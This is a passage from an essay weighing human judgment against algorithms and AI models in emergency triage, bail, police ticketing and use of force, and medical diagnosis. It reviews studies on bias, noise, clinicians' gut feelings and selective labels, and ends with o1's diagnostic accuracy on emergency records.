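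Among high-risk patients who had neither a test nor an ECG, 4.3 per cent had one of these serious events. Their doctors seem not to have considered heart trouble. If they had recognised the danger but decided that these patients were too frail for treatment, they would still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless and which doctors use at the slightest suspicion of a heart problem.

The researchers also compared shifts, because the staff on duty affect how readily a department tests. More testing made no measurable difference to patients on average. Among high-risk patients, though, the one-year death rate was about 2.5 percentage points (roughly a third) lower on the shifts that tested most than on those that tested least.

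The direction of that result is more believable than its size. In one of the researchers' examples, a high-risk patient arriving on a Monday evening had a 19.9 per cent chance of being tested in the tenth of shifts with the most testing and a 16.8 per cent chance in the tenth with the least. If testing about three percentage points more patients lowered the death rate by 2.5 points, roughly four in five of the extra tests prevented a death, which no heart treatment could achieve. The estimate may be imprecise, or staff on the shifts with more testing may also look after high-risk patients better in other ways. Low-risk patients did no better on those shifts, which is evidence against the second explanation.

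What made doctors misjudge the risk? Mullainathan and Obermeyer point to three mental shortcuts, though they call this evidence suggestive:

- **Too simple a picture of risk.** A formula with 49 variables best matched the doctors' choices, while one with 224 best predicted the test results. Doctors weighted the facts they used fairly well but ignored many small clues that add up.
- **Salience.** Doctors gave too much weight to facts that stand out, such as the patient's main symptom and age, and too little to old laboratory results.
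- **Representativeness.** Doctors judged risk partly by how closely a patient resembled the textbook picture of a heart attack. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than others with the same predicted risk.

Dana's mother would suffer from all of them, because her symptom is vague and atypical and the warning signs may be in last year's blood tests.

These errors raise testing for a patient who clutches his chest and lower it for one who feels tired and sick, so a hospital that orders the right number of tests can still give them to the wrong people. A general order to test less would not help much. The researchers sorted shifts into four groups by how much they tested. The lowest group tested 0.4 per cent of the lowest-risk patients and 5.8 per cent of the highest-risk patients, compared with 3.0 per cent and 32.3 per cent in the highest group. Some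 of that spread is probably chance, since a shift can land in the top group through luck, but the low-testing shifts plainly also tested fewer of the people who needed it.

The same over-testing and under-testing appeared in the Medicare records of 1.6 million older patients, but the evidence there is weaker, and the records contain no ECGs. More experienced doctors matched testing more closely to patients' risk, so training might fix part of the problem. Mullainathan and Obermeyer would give doctors the model's predictions and let them add what they observe.

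### Speeding tickets in Florida

Police records are a poor measure of police bias because they include only the people officers chose to stop. Suppose officers stop white drivers at 20 mph over the limit and Black drivers at 10 mph over, then ticket everyone they stop. The records will show equal treatment after the stop and make white drivers look more reckless.

*High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by matching data on 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida to the state's records of speeding violations. The drivers' phones transmitted their location and speed every ten seconds, according to a news release on EurekAlert! Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33 per cent more likely to get a ticket than white drivers travelling at the same speed, and they paid 23 to 34 per cent more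 in fines. The groups did not differ discernibly in how they drove, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025).

The difference is small in absolute terms. The largest estimate is about one extra ticket in 28 years of full-time driving. But Lyft drivers have good reason to be careful, and in 85 per cent of the readings they were not speeding. They were well over the limit in only 3.4 per cent, so the bias in those moments must be much larger than the average over all driving.

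Aggarwal and colleagues found that accident and re-offence rates did not explain the gap, and concluded that it pointed to animus against minorities. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because phone data can show that officers treated equal speeds unequally, but not whether they acted from hostility or from a false belief about who drives dangerously. The researchers also had to estimate many drivers' race with software that used names, photographs and home addresses. Errors in those estimates would usually make the measured gap smaller, so the true gap may be wider.

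A speeding ticket can also cost more than the fine, because insurers typically raise premiums after a citation, according to a research brief for the Cato Institute (2023). An insurer that never asks about race will therefore still charge minority drivers more for the same driving. The brief suggests that speed cameras could reduce selective enforcement.

Goncalves and Mello (2021), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, found a gentler kind of bias in the same police force, the Florida Highway Patrol. An early draft of their study covered nearly a million tickets from 2005 to 2015. Quartz reported that a driver 6 to 9 mph over the limit paid $125, while one who was 10 mph over paid at least $200. More than 30 per cent of all tickets were for exactly 9 mph over. Officers probably caught many of these drivers going faster and wrote down a lower number, because real speeds do not cluster like that. The higher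 fine gives drivers a reason to stay below 10 mph over, but it does not explain why so many would be at exactly 9 rather than 7 or 8.

White drivers got this break more often. Tickets at exactly 9 mph over made up 34 per cent of those for white drivers and 25 per cent of those for minority drivers, according to Gigafact (2021). Part of this gap could arise if the minority drivers officers stopped had been going faster, since an officer may be less willing to reduce 25 mph over to 9. Tickets from officers who never give the discount show how fast each group was actually going, and Goncalves and Mello correct for differences in speed. They estimated that 42 per cent of officers discriminated, which is too many for the force to blame on a few individuals, although more than half showed no such bias.

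Together, the two Florida studies suggest a problem with relying on official records. If officers write down lower speeds for white drivers, the bias is in the recorded speed itself. A researcher who compares fines at the same recorded speed will miss it, because everyone recorded at 9 mph over paid the same $125. Software trained on those tickets would learn that minority drivers speed more.

### Would ending leniency help?

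An officer who writes 9 instead of 14 spares the driver at least $75, and he may have a good reason, such as a clean record or a sick passenger. A minority driver who gets no discount pays only what the law prescribes, so he has nothing to appeal against, and he will probably never learn that the previous driver got one. Such mercy can still be unfair to everyone who doesn't receive it. Across thousands of tickets, it means that non-white drivers pay more for the same offence.

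A defender of discretion might reply that abolishing it would make treatment equal only by making it harsher. A simplified example shows when this is right. Take 100 white and 100 minority drivers, all of them really 10 mph over the limit, and suppose that officers give the discount to 34 of the white drivers and 25 of the minority drivers. The average fines are then:

White drivers: (34 × $125 + 66 × $200) / 100 = $174.50

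Minority drivers: (25 × $125 + 75 × $200) / 100 = $181.25

If officers recorded every speed truthfully and the fines stayed the same, everyone would pay $200. The gap would disappear, but minority drivers would pay $18.75 more on average than before, so equal treatment may not leave them better off overall.

But the state could change the fine. A flat $178 would raise almost exactly as much revenue as the current system, and the average minority driver would pay about $3 less than now. Or officers could extend the discount to nine more minority drivers, which would cost the state $675 and leave nobody else worse off, except perhaps other road users if lower fines encourage speeding. The reply is therefore an objection to ending leniency while keeping penalties that lawmakers set high because they assumed officers would reduce them, rather than to equal treatment itself.

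Goncalves and Mello suggest a remedy that keeps officers' discretion. They calculate that the force could reduce the racial gap by moving more lenient officers to places where more minority drivers travel, which need not reduce leniency overall. But an individual officer could still favour white drivers, so two people he stopped on the same road could still pay different fines.

The choice is starker in bail. Treatment could be equalised by detaining 2,609 more white defendants a year or by releasing 2,609 more Black defendants. Detaining more white defendants would jail people only to close a statistical gap, while releasing more Black defendants would spare them jail but lead to some missed court dates and new crimes. Arnold and colleagues simulated quotas that would fix each judge's release rates by race but leave the judge to choose which defendants to release. They found that applying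 the quotas only to the most discriminatory judges would cut the average gap by 36 per cent.

A flat fine also takes that choice away. Dana would pay $178 for rushing her mother to hospital, the same as a driver late for the cinema. How much is lost depends on why officers give discounts now. The Florida figures show that race affects who gets a discount, but they don't show how often the officer had a good reason to give one.

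## What harm does human judgment prevent?

Human judgment prevents harm when a person notices that a rule or plan is about to fail and does something else. The psychologist James Reason is best known for his work on how errors cause disasters, but in *The Human Contribution* (2008) he described people both as hazards and as heroes who improvise when a system is failing and prevent a catastrophe.

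### The same habit saves and kills

A hospital case in Reason's chapter *Individual and Collective Mindfulness* shows how one member of a team can catch another's dangerous mistake. During heart surgery on a newborn, a surgeon forgot to remove a swab from the chest. The scrub nurse, who passes the instruments and counts the swabs, kept telling the team that one was missing, but the surgeon kept operating. After ten minutes she said she would hand him nothing more. He had to stop and look, and he found the swab, which had been pressing on one of the baby's coronary arteries.

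The other patient was an 18-year-old in Nottingham who had largely recovered from leukaemia. In January 2001 he was due one drug by injection into the spine and another, vincristine, into a vein. Vincristine in the spine causes nerve damage that is usually irreversible. The hospital's protocol required staff to pack the two drugs separately and give them on different days, but this patient often missed appointments, so somebody put both in one package to spare him a second visit. A registrar three days into his post agreed to supervise the treatment because he wanted to help and nobody else seemed to be free, although supervising was not yet part of his duties. A junior doctor injected the vincristine into the spine, and the patient died just over three weeks later. Reason describes the well-meant decisions that led to his death as a "lethal convergence of benevolence".

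In *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) turn the pattern into a general theory. People constantly adjust their work to the conditions they find, and these adjustments explain both why things usually go right and why they sometimes go wrong. They argue that strict compliance is unrealistic because some health systems have more than 2,000 policies in force, and a doctor who reread a fifty-page asthma guideline for every asthma patient would have almost no time left for treatment. In earlier slides, Hollnagel (2010) asked whether the people who get the blame for most failures should also get the credit when 9,999 events in 10,000 go well. Hollnagel (2017) concluded that restricting variation to remove failures will also remove successful work.

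Critics doubt that Hollnagel's approach is much of a theory. *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022) quotes him calling it a new perspective, and it is hard to see what could prove a perspective wrong. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) complains that the failure-hunting approach Hollnagel criticises bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years.

The theory that people adjust to real conditions predicts that they will depart from protocol in the cases where it fails, and that banning these departures will cause new harm somewhere. The theory would be wrong about a particular job if people's departures did no better than random ones, or if a hospital banned them and fewer patients came to harm overall.

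Some of the variation in courts seems to count against the theory. When a New York defendant's chance of release depends on which judge is on the rota, the variation comes from the judge rather than from conditions in the case, and removing it need not prevent any rescues. The swab story also supports Hollnagel less than it seems to, because the nurse was enforcing a routine count and the surgeon was departing from it. A device that counted swabs and locked the instrument tray might have stopped him sooner. Hollnagel and colleagues accept that some work, such as flying or making medicines, needs few adjustments because engineers control the conditions and managers can halt the work when those conditions turn bad. An emergency department can't halt its work in this way.

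### Why rescues go unrecorded

The organisational theorist Karl Weick, quoted by Reason, called reliability "a dynamic non-event": people work hard to keep things normal, so nothing happens. Hollnagel and colleagues point out that regulators demand detailed reports on accidents but ask for almost nothing about work that goes well. A good departure from protocol is therefore harder to notice than an error, which may lead to a death, an inquiry or an appeal. In the Arizona Troopers Association's *I Didn't Kill Him and Nobody Cared*, an officer who did not shoot a man recalls filing his report at the station and going on to the next call.

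Suppose a triage nurse departs from protocol for 100 patients in a year. Ten of those she moves up the queue would otherwise have died waiting, and four of those she moves down die because of it. Banning departures would prevent the four deaths but cause the other ten, a net increase of six deaths a year. The hospital's incident file will record only the four deaths, however, so a manager who reads it will conclude that a ban would save four lives a year. The manager would not discover the mistake after the ban, because the staff would have followed protocol in the ten fatal cases and nobody would report an error. A comparison between nurses and software therefore has to count every death under each arrangement, whether or not anyone called it a mistake.

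The same gap can distort software's predictions. If the nurse moves Dana's mother to Category 2 and a doctor treats her in time, the hospital's records will show a patient with normal readings and a vague complaint who did well. A model trained on thousands of such records may predict that patients like her can safely wait, even though they did well only because nurses did not make them wait. This is related to the selective labels problem, because nobody sees what would have happened without the nurse.

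But missing records don't prove that rescues are common. Some of the harm from discretion is just as hard to see. When the nurse moved Dana's mother ahead, someone else waited longer. People also retell their rescues and forget their false alarms. The only way to find out how common rescues are is to write down each judgment before anyone knows the outcome.

### Gut feelings about sick children

Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, studied 3,890 acutely ill children seen by family doctors and community paediatricians in Flanders. At the end of each consultation, before any test results arrived, the doctor recorded whether the history and examination suggested a serious illness, and also whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even without knowing why.

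The doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill, and six of these later went to hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had had a gut feeling about two of the six, and about 44 children who turned out to be fine. Acting on every gut feeling could therefore have caught two missed cases at the cost of 44 false alarms. The usual measure of such a signal is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often it appears in sick and in healthy children:

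(2 / 6) / (44 / 3,363) ≈ 25

The feeling was about 25 times as common with children who were seriously ill as with those who were not. Such infections were so rare in this group that only 1 in 23 of the children who prompted the feeling had a serious infection, but the rate across the whole group was roughly 1 in 560. That difference seems large enough to justify a second opinion.

Two children are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the likelihood ratio runs from 8 to 82. The catches are also hypothetical, because a gut feeling protects a child only if the doctor acts on it. Of the 21 children in the whole study who needed hospital treatment for a serious infection, the doctors failed to refer nine at the first visit, including four about whom they had had a gut feeling.

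The feeling had identifiable triggers. Apart from a history of convulsions, the strongest was a parent's concern that this illness was unlike earlier ones. The child's drowsiness and breathing also mattered. Senior doctors had such feelings less often than junior ones, and theirs were no more accurate. Van den Bruel and colleagues suspect that experienced doctors have learned to treat these clues as part of the ordinary examination.

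A larger and less encouraging study, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018), followed 8,394 children with a cough and a respiratory infection who saw family doctors or nurses in England. The clinicians had a gut feeling about a fifth of the children, who were more than twice as likely as the rest to go into hospital within 30 days. But the link almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for other facts about the child, mainly wheezing and recession, in which the skin around the ribs sucks inwards with each breath. A gut feeling about a child who seemed only mildly ill, which is closer to the Flemish definition, did not predict admission either, although too few children fitted this definition to rule out a useful effect.

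Only one of these studies, *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues, 2019), was set in an emergency department. It enrolled 162 feverish children in Riga, after other staff had sent the mildest cases elsewhere.

| Study | Children | Outcome | With a gut feeling | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Bruel and colleagues | Family practice; illness judged not serious | Hospital stay for serious infection | 2 of 46 (4.3%) | 4 of 3,323 (0.1%) |
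| Turnbull and colleagues | Family practice; cough and respiratory infection | Hospital admission within 30 days | 30 of 1,706 (1.8%) | 48 of 6,671 (0.7%) |
| Urbane and colleagues | Emergency department; fever | Serious bacterial infection | 23 of 42 (55%) | 23 of 120 (19%) |

In Riga, doctors did not have the feeling in half of the cases of serious infection, and its likelihood ratio was only 3.1. In 21 of the 23 cases where the feeling was right, the doctor had also noted a standard warning sign such as drowsiness or fast breathing. A checklist might therefore have caught nearly all of them, though perhaps with more false alarms. Doctors did better when they felt reassured. They felt sure that 46 children had a passing illness, and two of those children had a serious infection.

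The doctors in the English study prescribed antibiotics to 82 per cent of the children who worried them. If that treatment kept some out of hospital, correct gut feelings would have looked like false alarms, which could explain the result. Turnbull and colleagues doubt this, because two studies they cite, one of adults and one of children, found that antibiotics did not reduce admissions. A simpler explanation is that a gut feeling mostly sums up signs the clinician has noticed but not yet put into words. If so, adding the feeling would do little to improve the assessment of a computer already given the wheeze and the recession, but someone would still have to examine the child's chest.

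A formula can also include a doctor's gut feeling. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule for family doctors that largely rules out serious infection if the child is not breathless, has no temperature above 39.5°C, does not have diarrhoea while aged 12 to 30 months, and gives the doctor no gut feeling that something is wrong. The rule flags 97 per cent of seriously ill children and clears 87 per cent of the others. It is poorly suited to full automation because one of its four inputs is the doctor's own sense that something is wrong.

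### Nurses who worry

Nurses on hospital wards often sense that a patient is getting worse before routine measurements show it, according to the systematic review *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015). Many hospitals have made use of this. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) notes that early warning systems, which add up points for abnormal vital signs, often let a nurse call for help because of worry alone. It also acknowledges that the meaning of "worry" isn't always clear, which makes it hard to compare figures between hospitals.

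In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses in four adult units scored their worry about each patient on a five-point scale at the start of every shift and again whenever it changed. From scores for 31,159 patient-shifts, the researchers concluded that worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours. Only 169 deterioration events occurred, about one in every 184 patient-shifts. Even if nurses had worried on just one shift in 20 and had missed nobody, about nine in ten worries would have been false alarms. That rate is tolerable if a worry brings a doctor to the bedside for five minutes, but much less so if it sends the patient to intensive care.

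Better sensors may not make nurses redundant. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* found that, among surgical patients who wore wireless monitors, a checklist of nurses' worries still helped to identify those with complications. Nurses were often worried because a patient had reported feeling worse. An LLM could in principle collect these reports too, if patients were willing and able to talk to it.

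All these nurses worked on wards, where they could watch a patient for hours. A triage nurse has only a minute or two with each patient, so the ward results may not apply to triage.

### Equity and mercy

Judges also depart from rules, and Aristotle gave the classic defence of the practice. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that laws have to be general, although no general statement is right in every case. Lawmakers know this and write for the usual case. In an unusual case, the judge should decide as the lawmaker would have done if he had been there. Aristotle calls this correction equity, and compares it to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone. In the *Rhetoric*, his example is a man who strikes somebody while wearing a ring. If the law sets a penalty for wounding with iron, he is guilty under its wording, even though the lawmakers did not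 have rings in mind.

Equity in this sense gives the man with the ring only what the law was meant to give him, so it isn't kindness. Mercy goes further. The Roman philosopher Seneca, in an essay addressed to the emperor Nero, treats it as leniency towards someone the ruler could rightly punish more severely. The magistrate who halves Dana's fine is applying equity if lawmakers would have made an exception for a daughter driving to hospital, had they thought of her, and showing mercy if they would have fined her anyway.

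Equity and mercy have both had critics for centuries. The English lawyer John Selden joked that equity varied with the length of the Chancellor's foot, because the Court of Chancery followed the conscience of whoever ran it. In the terms used here, he was complaining about noise. Mercy faces a dilemma. If Dana's reason justifies half the fine, every driver with the same reason should pay half, and lawmakers could write that into a rule for software to apply. If it doesn't, a magistrate who halves the fine is playing favourites.

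The best argument for leaving exceptions to human judgment is Aristotle's, that nobody can list in advance all the good reasons for breaking a law. This is a strong argument for letting a person hear unusual cases, but a weaker one for giving every magistrate full discretion in familiar cases, such as a drive to hospital, which a lawmaker could have foreseen.

### What happens to people whom courts spare

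To study whether leniency prevents harm, economists have compared defendants who happened to get lenient officials with those who happened to get strict ones, as in the New York bail study.

*The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) examines bail decisions in Philadelphia and Miami. Detention made defendants more likely to plead guilty and less likely to have a formal job later. It had no net effect on crime, because it prevented offences before trial but led to more afterwards. *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (Agan, Doleac and Harvey, 2023) examines prosecutors' decisions in the county that includes Boston. Among defendants whose outcome depended on which prosecutor they were assigned, dropping a minor nonviolent charge cut the chance of a new criminal complaint within two years by about half. The benefit was greatest for people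 without a criminal record, presumably because they had the most to lose from getting one.

But leniency does not always help. *Incarceration, Recidivism, and Employment* (Bhuller and colleagues, 2020) found that prison in Norway substantially reduced reoffending. The reduction came from people who had been out of work beforehand, many of whom took part in job programmes because of their sentence. A Norwegian judge who spared an unemployed defendant prison out of pity may have made him more likely to offend again.

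These studies are careful, but they test leniency rather than judgment. A lenient prosecutor in Boston drops more cases than a colleague does, but the result doesn't show that he drops the right ones or has good reasons. Software told to drop more minor charges might do as much good. It is a separate question whether judges choose well when they decide whom to spare, for example when they are more lenient with young defendants than a risk score advises.

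### Officers who held their fire

Pinizzotto and three colleagues asked 295 American police officers about situations in which the law allowed them to shoot. Roughly 70 per cent had been in at least one. According to Police1's *The rarity of deadly force*, the officers recalled 1,189 such situations and held their fire in 1,102 of them, or 93 per cent.

The law permits an officer to shoot in these situations but doesn't require it. A machine that fired whenever the law allowed would have fired 1,189 times. Its designers could give it a stricter rule, and it could wait longer than a frightened officer because it has no life of its own to protect. The survey is therefore an argument against automating the legal limit, but we can learn little from it about a machine built to be cautious.

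The figures also rely entirely on the officers' own accounts, which nobody checked against reports. The officers gave them during a training course, after an average of 17 years in the job. They judged for themselves whether the shots they didn't fire would have been lawful, and those who like to think of themselves as restrained may remember more of these occasions. The survey also could not include officers who held their fire and were killed.

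The 87 shootings in the smaller survey can be checked roughly against a nationally representative survey of 7,917 officers. Police Magazine's *Research Says 27% of Officers Have Fired Their Guns on Duty* reports that 27 per cent of those officers had fired at some point in their careers. The 87 shootings come to 29 per 100 officers, which is similar, although some officers may have fired more than once. The 1,102 decisions not to shoot cannot be checked in this way because, as *What Factors Influence an Officer’s Decision to Shoot?* explains, the available data on police shootings leave out the times when officers chose not to use deadly force. If the officers had fired, not every shot would have killed somebody, since officers often miss.

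Restraint can also lead to deaths. The FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin, which published the restraint survey in 2012, had earlier published *Reluctance To Use Deadly Force* (Williams, 1999), an article on the causes of that reluctance and how to overcome it. The survey's totals don't show how many of the people officers spared later hurt someone.

Pickering and Klinger (2022), in *Shooting and Holding Fire in Police Work*, made a better comparison by examining the decisions of 82 officers in incidents where some officers fired and others did not. The actions of other officers had a notable influence on whether an officer fired. An officer who holds fire may therefore have judged the suspect correctly, or may only have seen that a colleague had him covered. If two officers with the same view of the same man decide differently, the difference is noise, even when one of the decisions saves his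 life.

### Officers who refuse orders

Police officers can also prevent harm by refusing an order. In *Losing Humanity*, a report on autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch (2012) argued that a dictator who wants to attack his own people must worry that his troops will turn on him, and that machines would remove this worry. The argument applies at least as well to police, since controlling a population is part of their job.

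Officials sometimes refuse to carry out harmful orders. After Switzerland closed its border to Jewish refugees in 1938, Paul Grüninger, the police commander in St Gallen, let in hundreds of them, or several thousand by some counts, and falsified their papers. The cantonal government dismissed him and a court convicted him. Another court cleared him in 1995, more than twenty years after his death. The order he defied was lawful at the time, so software that refused only unlawful orders would have turned the refugees away.

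Even rare refusals might matter when a crime needs many hands. If each of 100 officers has a 2 per cent chance of refusing, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

One person's refusal rarely prevents the harm, however. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a battalion of nearly 500 German reserve policemen whom the Nazi authorities sent to the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942. Before the killing began, their commander offered to excuse men who did not feel up to it. Refusing carried little risk, but only about a dozen stepped forward. Others dropped out during the day, but most did not, and the battalion shot about 1,500 Jews.

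The psychologist Stanley Milgram found similar obedience in the laboratory. In his *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), 26 of 40 volunteers obeyed an experimenter's orders to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest setting. In a later version, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest setting. Refusal seems to spread when people can see it, much as officers in Pickering and Klinger's incidents took their cue from colleagues. A force in which a few officers supervise many machines would have fewer people to set that example.

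Officers who are free to refuse an unlawful order to fire on a march can also refuse a lawful order to protect a march they dislike.

### Which evidence is strongest?

The clinical studies offer the best evidence that judgment itself prevents harm, because doctors and nurses recorded their worries before they knew the outcome. These studies support letting a worried clinician call for help even when the protocol does not require it. They give much less reason to let a clinician overrule a warning because a patient seems fine, although the doctors in Riga who felt reassured were usually right.

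The court studies have a stronger design than the clinical ones because defendants were assigned to officials by chance. However, a more lenient rule could produce many of the same benefits without a human decision in each case.

The police survey is much weaker evidence than the other two sources. Its results make it plausible that officers often hold fire when they could lawfully shoot, but the 93 per cent figure is too uncertain to use as a standard for a machine.

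The evidence that human judgment prevents harm is weakest for unlawful orders, because a few remarkable people refused them but many others obeyed. Such orders could also do the most harm, so even an unreliable check may be worth keeping. The state would have to protect officers who disobey, since Grüninger lost his career and died poor after doing so.

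## Do machines make fewer errors on the same cases?

Software could make fewer mistakes than people overall, even though human judgment sometimes saves lives. To find out, researchers need to give both the same cases and check their answers against what happened. This is difficult for bail decisions because nobody sees how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, a problem known as selective labels.

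### What would the jailed defendants have done?

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants whose files look alike. All are young, face a charge of minor theft and have one earlier arrest. She releases 60, six of whom miss court, and jails the other 40. A model trained on her records would put the risk of missing court at one in ten for all 100, and a court that followed the model might release everyone.

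Whether that is wise depends on why she jailed the 40. If she chose them on a whim, they would have behaved like the rest, and four would have missed court. But she may have noticed something that the files leave out, for example that they had nowhere to live, and perhaps half of them would have disappeared. The number of missed court dates after releasing everyone would then be:

If she chose on a whim: 6 + (10% × 40) = 10

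If she saw a warning sign: 6 + (50% × 40) = 26

The court's records would be the same in both cases. Relying on them makes the machine look better than it is, because they leave out the defendants whom the judge assessed more accurately than the machine did.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks from ECGs, explains that medical researchers call the same problem verification bias. A model can do well on the patients doctors chose to test and badly on the rest.

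### Letting a model choose whom to jail

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues found a way round part of the problem, using more than 500,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Their model predicted whether a defendant would miss court, according to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of their 2017 working paper. It used case information that the judges also had, but not race or ethnicity.

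Jailing a released defendant is easier to simulate than releasing a jailed one, because a defendant in jail cannot miss court. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore started with the lenient judges, who jailed few defendants and so left few outcomes unknown, and used the model to choose which additional defendants to jail.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 do. By jailing ten more people, the strict judge prevents four missed court dates. Now suppose the model picks ten people to jail from the lenient judge's 90. If the records show that seven of those ten missed court, jailing them would have prevented seven missed dates. This requires no guess about how anyone would behave, because all 90 were released and their outcomes were recorded.

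The real results were similar. If the stricter judges had chosen their extra defendants by predicted risk, they could have prevented 75.8 per cent more failures while jailing the same number of people. Or they could have prevented the same number of failures with fewer than half the extra jailings.

A model that decided every case would also release some people whom judges had jailed, and Kleinberg and colleagues had to guess how those people would have behaved. If they would have behaved like similar defendants whom judges released, missed court dates would fall by 24.7 per cent with no change in the number in jail. If every one of them would have failed to appear, the fall would still be 14.4 per cent. Alternatively, the city could have kept missed court dates constant and jailed 41.9 per cent fewer people, or 18.5 per cent fewer on the pessimistic assumption. In the published study, the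 "crime" in these figures is missed court dates, not offences such as robbery. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, other kinds of crime fell by 11.1 per cent in the simulation.

The judges did worst with the riskiest defendants. They released about half of the 1 per cent whom the model rated most likely to miss court, and those released failed to appear 3.6 times as often as defendants in general. What a judge knew and the model did not does not easily justify these releases, because the defendants missed court so often. The model's gains did not depend on jailing more Black and Hispanic people. When Kleinberg and colleagues prevented either group from making up a larger share of those jailed than of all defendants, missed court dates still fell by 23.0 per cent, compared with 24.7 per cent without that limit.

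A judge might still reply that she was not trying to minimise missed court dates. If she releases a mother to keep her children out of care, knowing the mother may not come back, the simulation counts that choice as an error. The economist Ashesh Rambachan tested this defence on 758,027 New York decisions. Courthouse News reports that he found at least 32 per cent of judges made decisions "inconsistent with expected utility maximization". Roughly, no consistent way of weighing jail against the risk of release would explain their choices if they were judging that risk accurately. So many judges are making real mistakes, but the defence could still hold for many of the others.

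### Cruder tools do worse

Kleinberg and colleagues built their model for research, but *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) analysed a randomised trial in which a judge saw a risk assessment tool's recommendations in some cases and not in others. Such a tool is a formula that scores the chance of an outcome such as a missed court date. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail any more accurate, and replacing the judge with the tool's score, or with an LLM, would have made them less accurate.

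This conflicts with the New York results less than it seems to. Tools of this kind usually add up points for a handful of facts, while the New York model was trained on hundreds of thousands of local cases. An LLM may have been trained on a great deal of legal text but have no data on how often defendants in a particular county return to court.

Amateurs can predict reoffending about as well as a crude tool. Dressel and Farid gave short descriptions of real defendants to 400 people recruited online and asked who would reoffend within two years. They were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS, a commercial tool that many American courts use. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people in three other sets of cases. The gap was widest when participants got no immediate feedback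 on their answers. Judges don't get immediate feedback either, since a defendant who reoffends may do so a year later and appear before a different judge.

The comparison also depends on what the court counts. When New York City built its own release tool, the researchers tried leaving out arrests for fare-dodging and marijuana, which narrowed the racial disparity by 0.4 per cent and made the tool slightly less accurate. Judges objected to a "policy thumb" on the data, according to the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice's *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, and the researchers put the arrests back. In 2019 the state stopped judges from setting bail for almost all misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies, and the researchers had to check whether the tool was still accurate. The gains Kleinberg and colleagues found come from the years before that law, so a court today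 could not rely on them.

### OpenAI's o1 on emergency records

The diagnosis study that Semafor covered avoids most of these difficulties, because doctors usually find out eventually what was wrong with a patient. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, with two attending physicians on the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and each physician listed up to five possible diagnoses at three stages, using only what the record contained at that point. The table gives the share of lists that included the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

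| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the count was 51 patients for the model, compared with 42 and 38 for the physicians. The model's lead was statistically significant at the first two stages but not at admission, when both the model and the physicians had more information.

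Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing where they came from. Doctors and LLMs write differently, so the researchers used software to disguise the answers. Their preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes how it reduced each answer to a plain ranked list and spelled out the abbreviations. The disguise worked, since one scorer chose "can't tell" for 83.6 per cent of the lists when asked to guess the source, and the other for 94.4 per cent. The scores are less certain, because the two physicians agreed on only 54 per cent of them and had to settle the rest by discussion.

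These results give only limited support for replacing anyone in an emergency department. The two physicians were specialists in internal medicine, and emergency physicians might have done better with so little information. The sample included only patients admitted to a medical ward or intensive care, so it left out everyone doctors sent home, including anyone sent home by mistake. o1 also relied on human judgment, because the triage record contained the nurse's note, a presumptive diagnosis and the urgency level the nurse had chosen. A fully automatic system would have to make that judgment itself.

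Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. The model and the physicians worked only from text, so they could not see the patient's colour or hear the distress in her voice. Decisions in an emergency department also mostly concern urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient goes next, rather than the exact diagnosis. A man with crushing chest pain needs a bed and an ECG at once, whatever the cause. In another of their experiments, an earlier version of o1 typically listed 92 per cent of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss at triage, which was not significantly more than the doctors listed.

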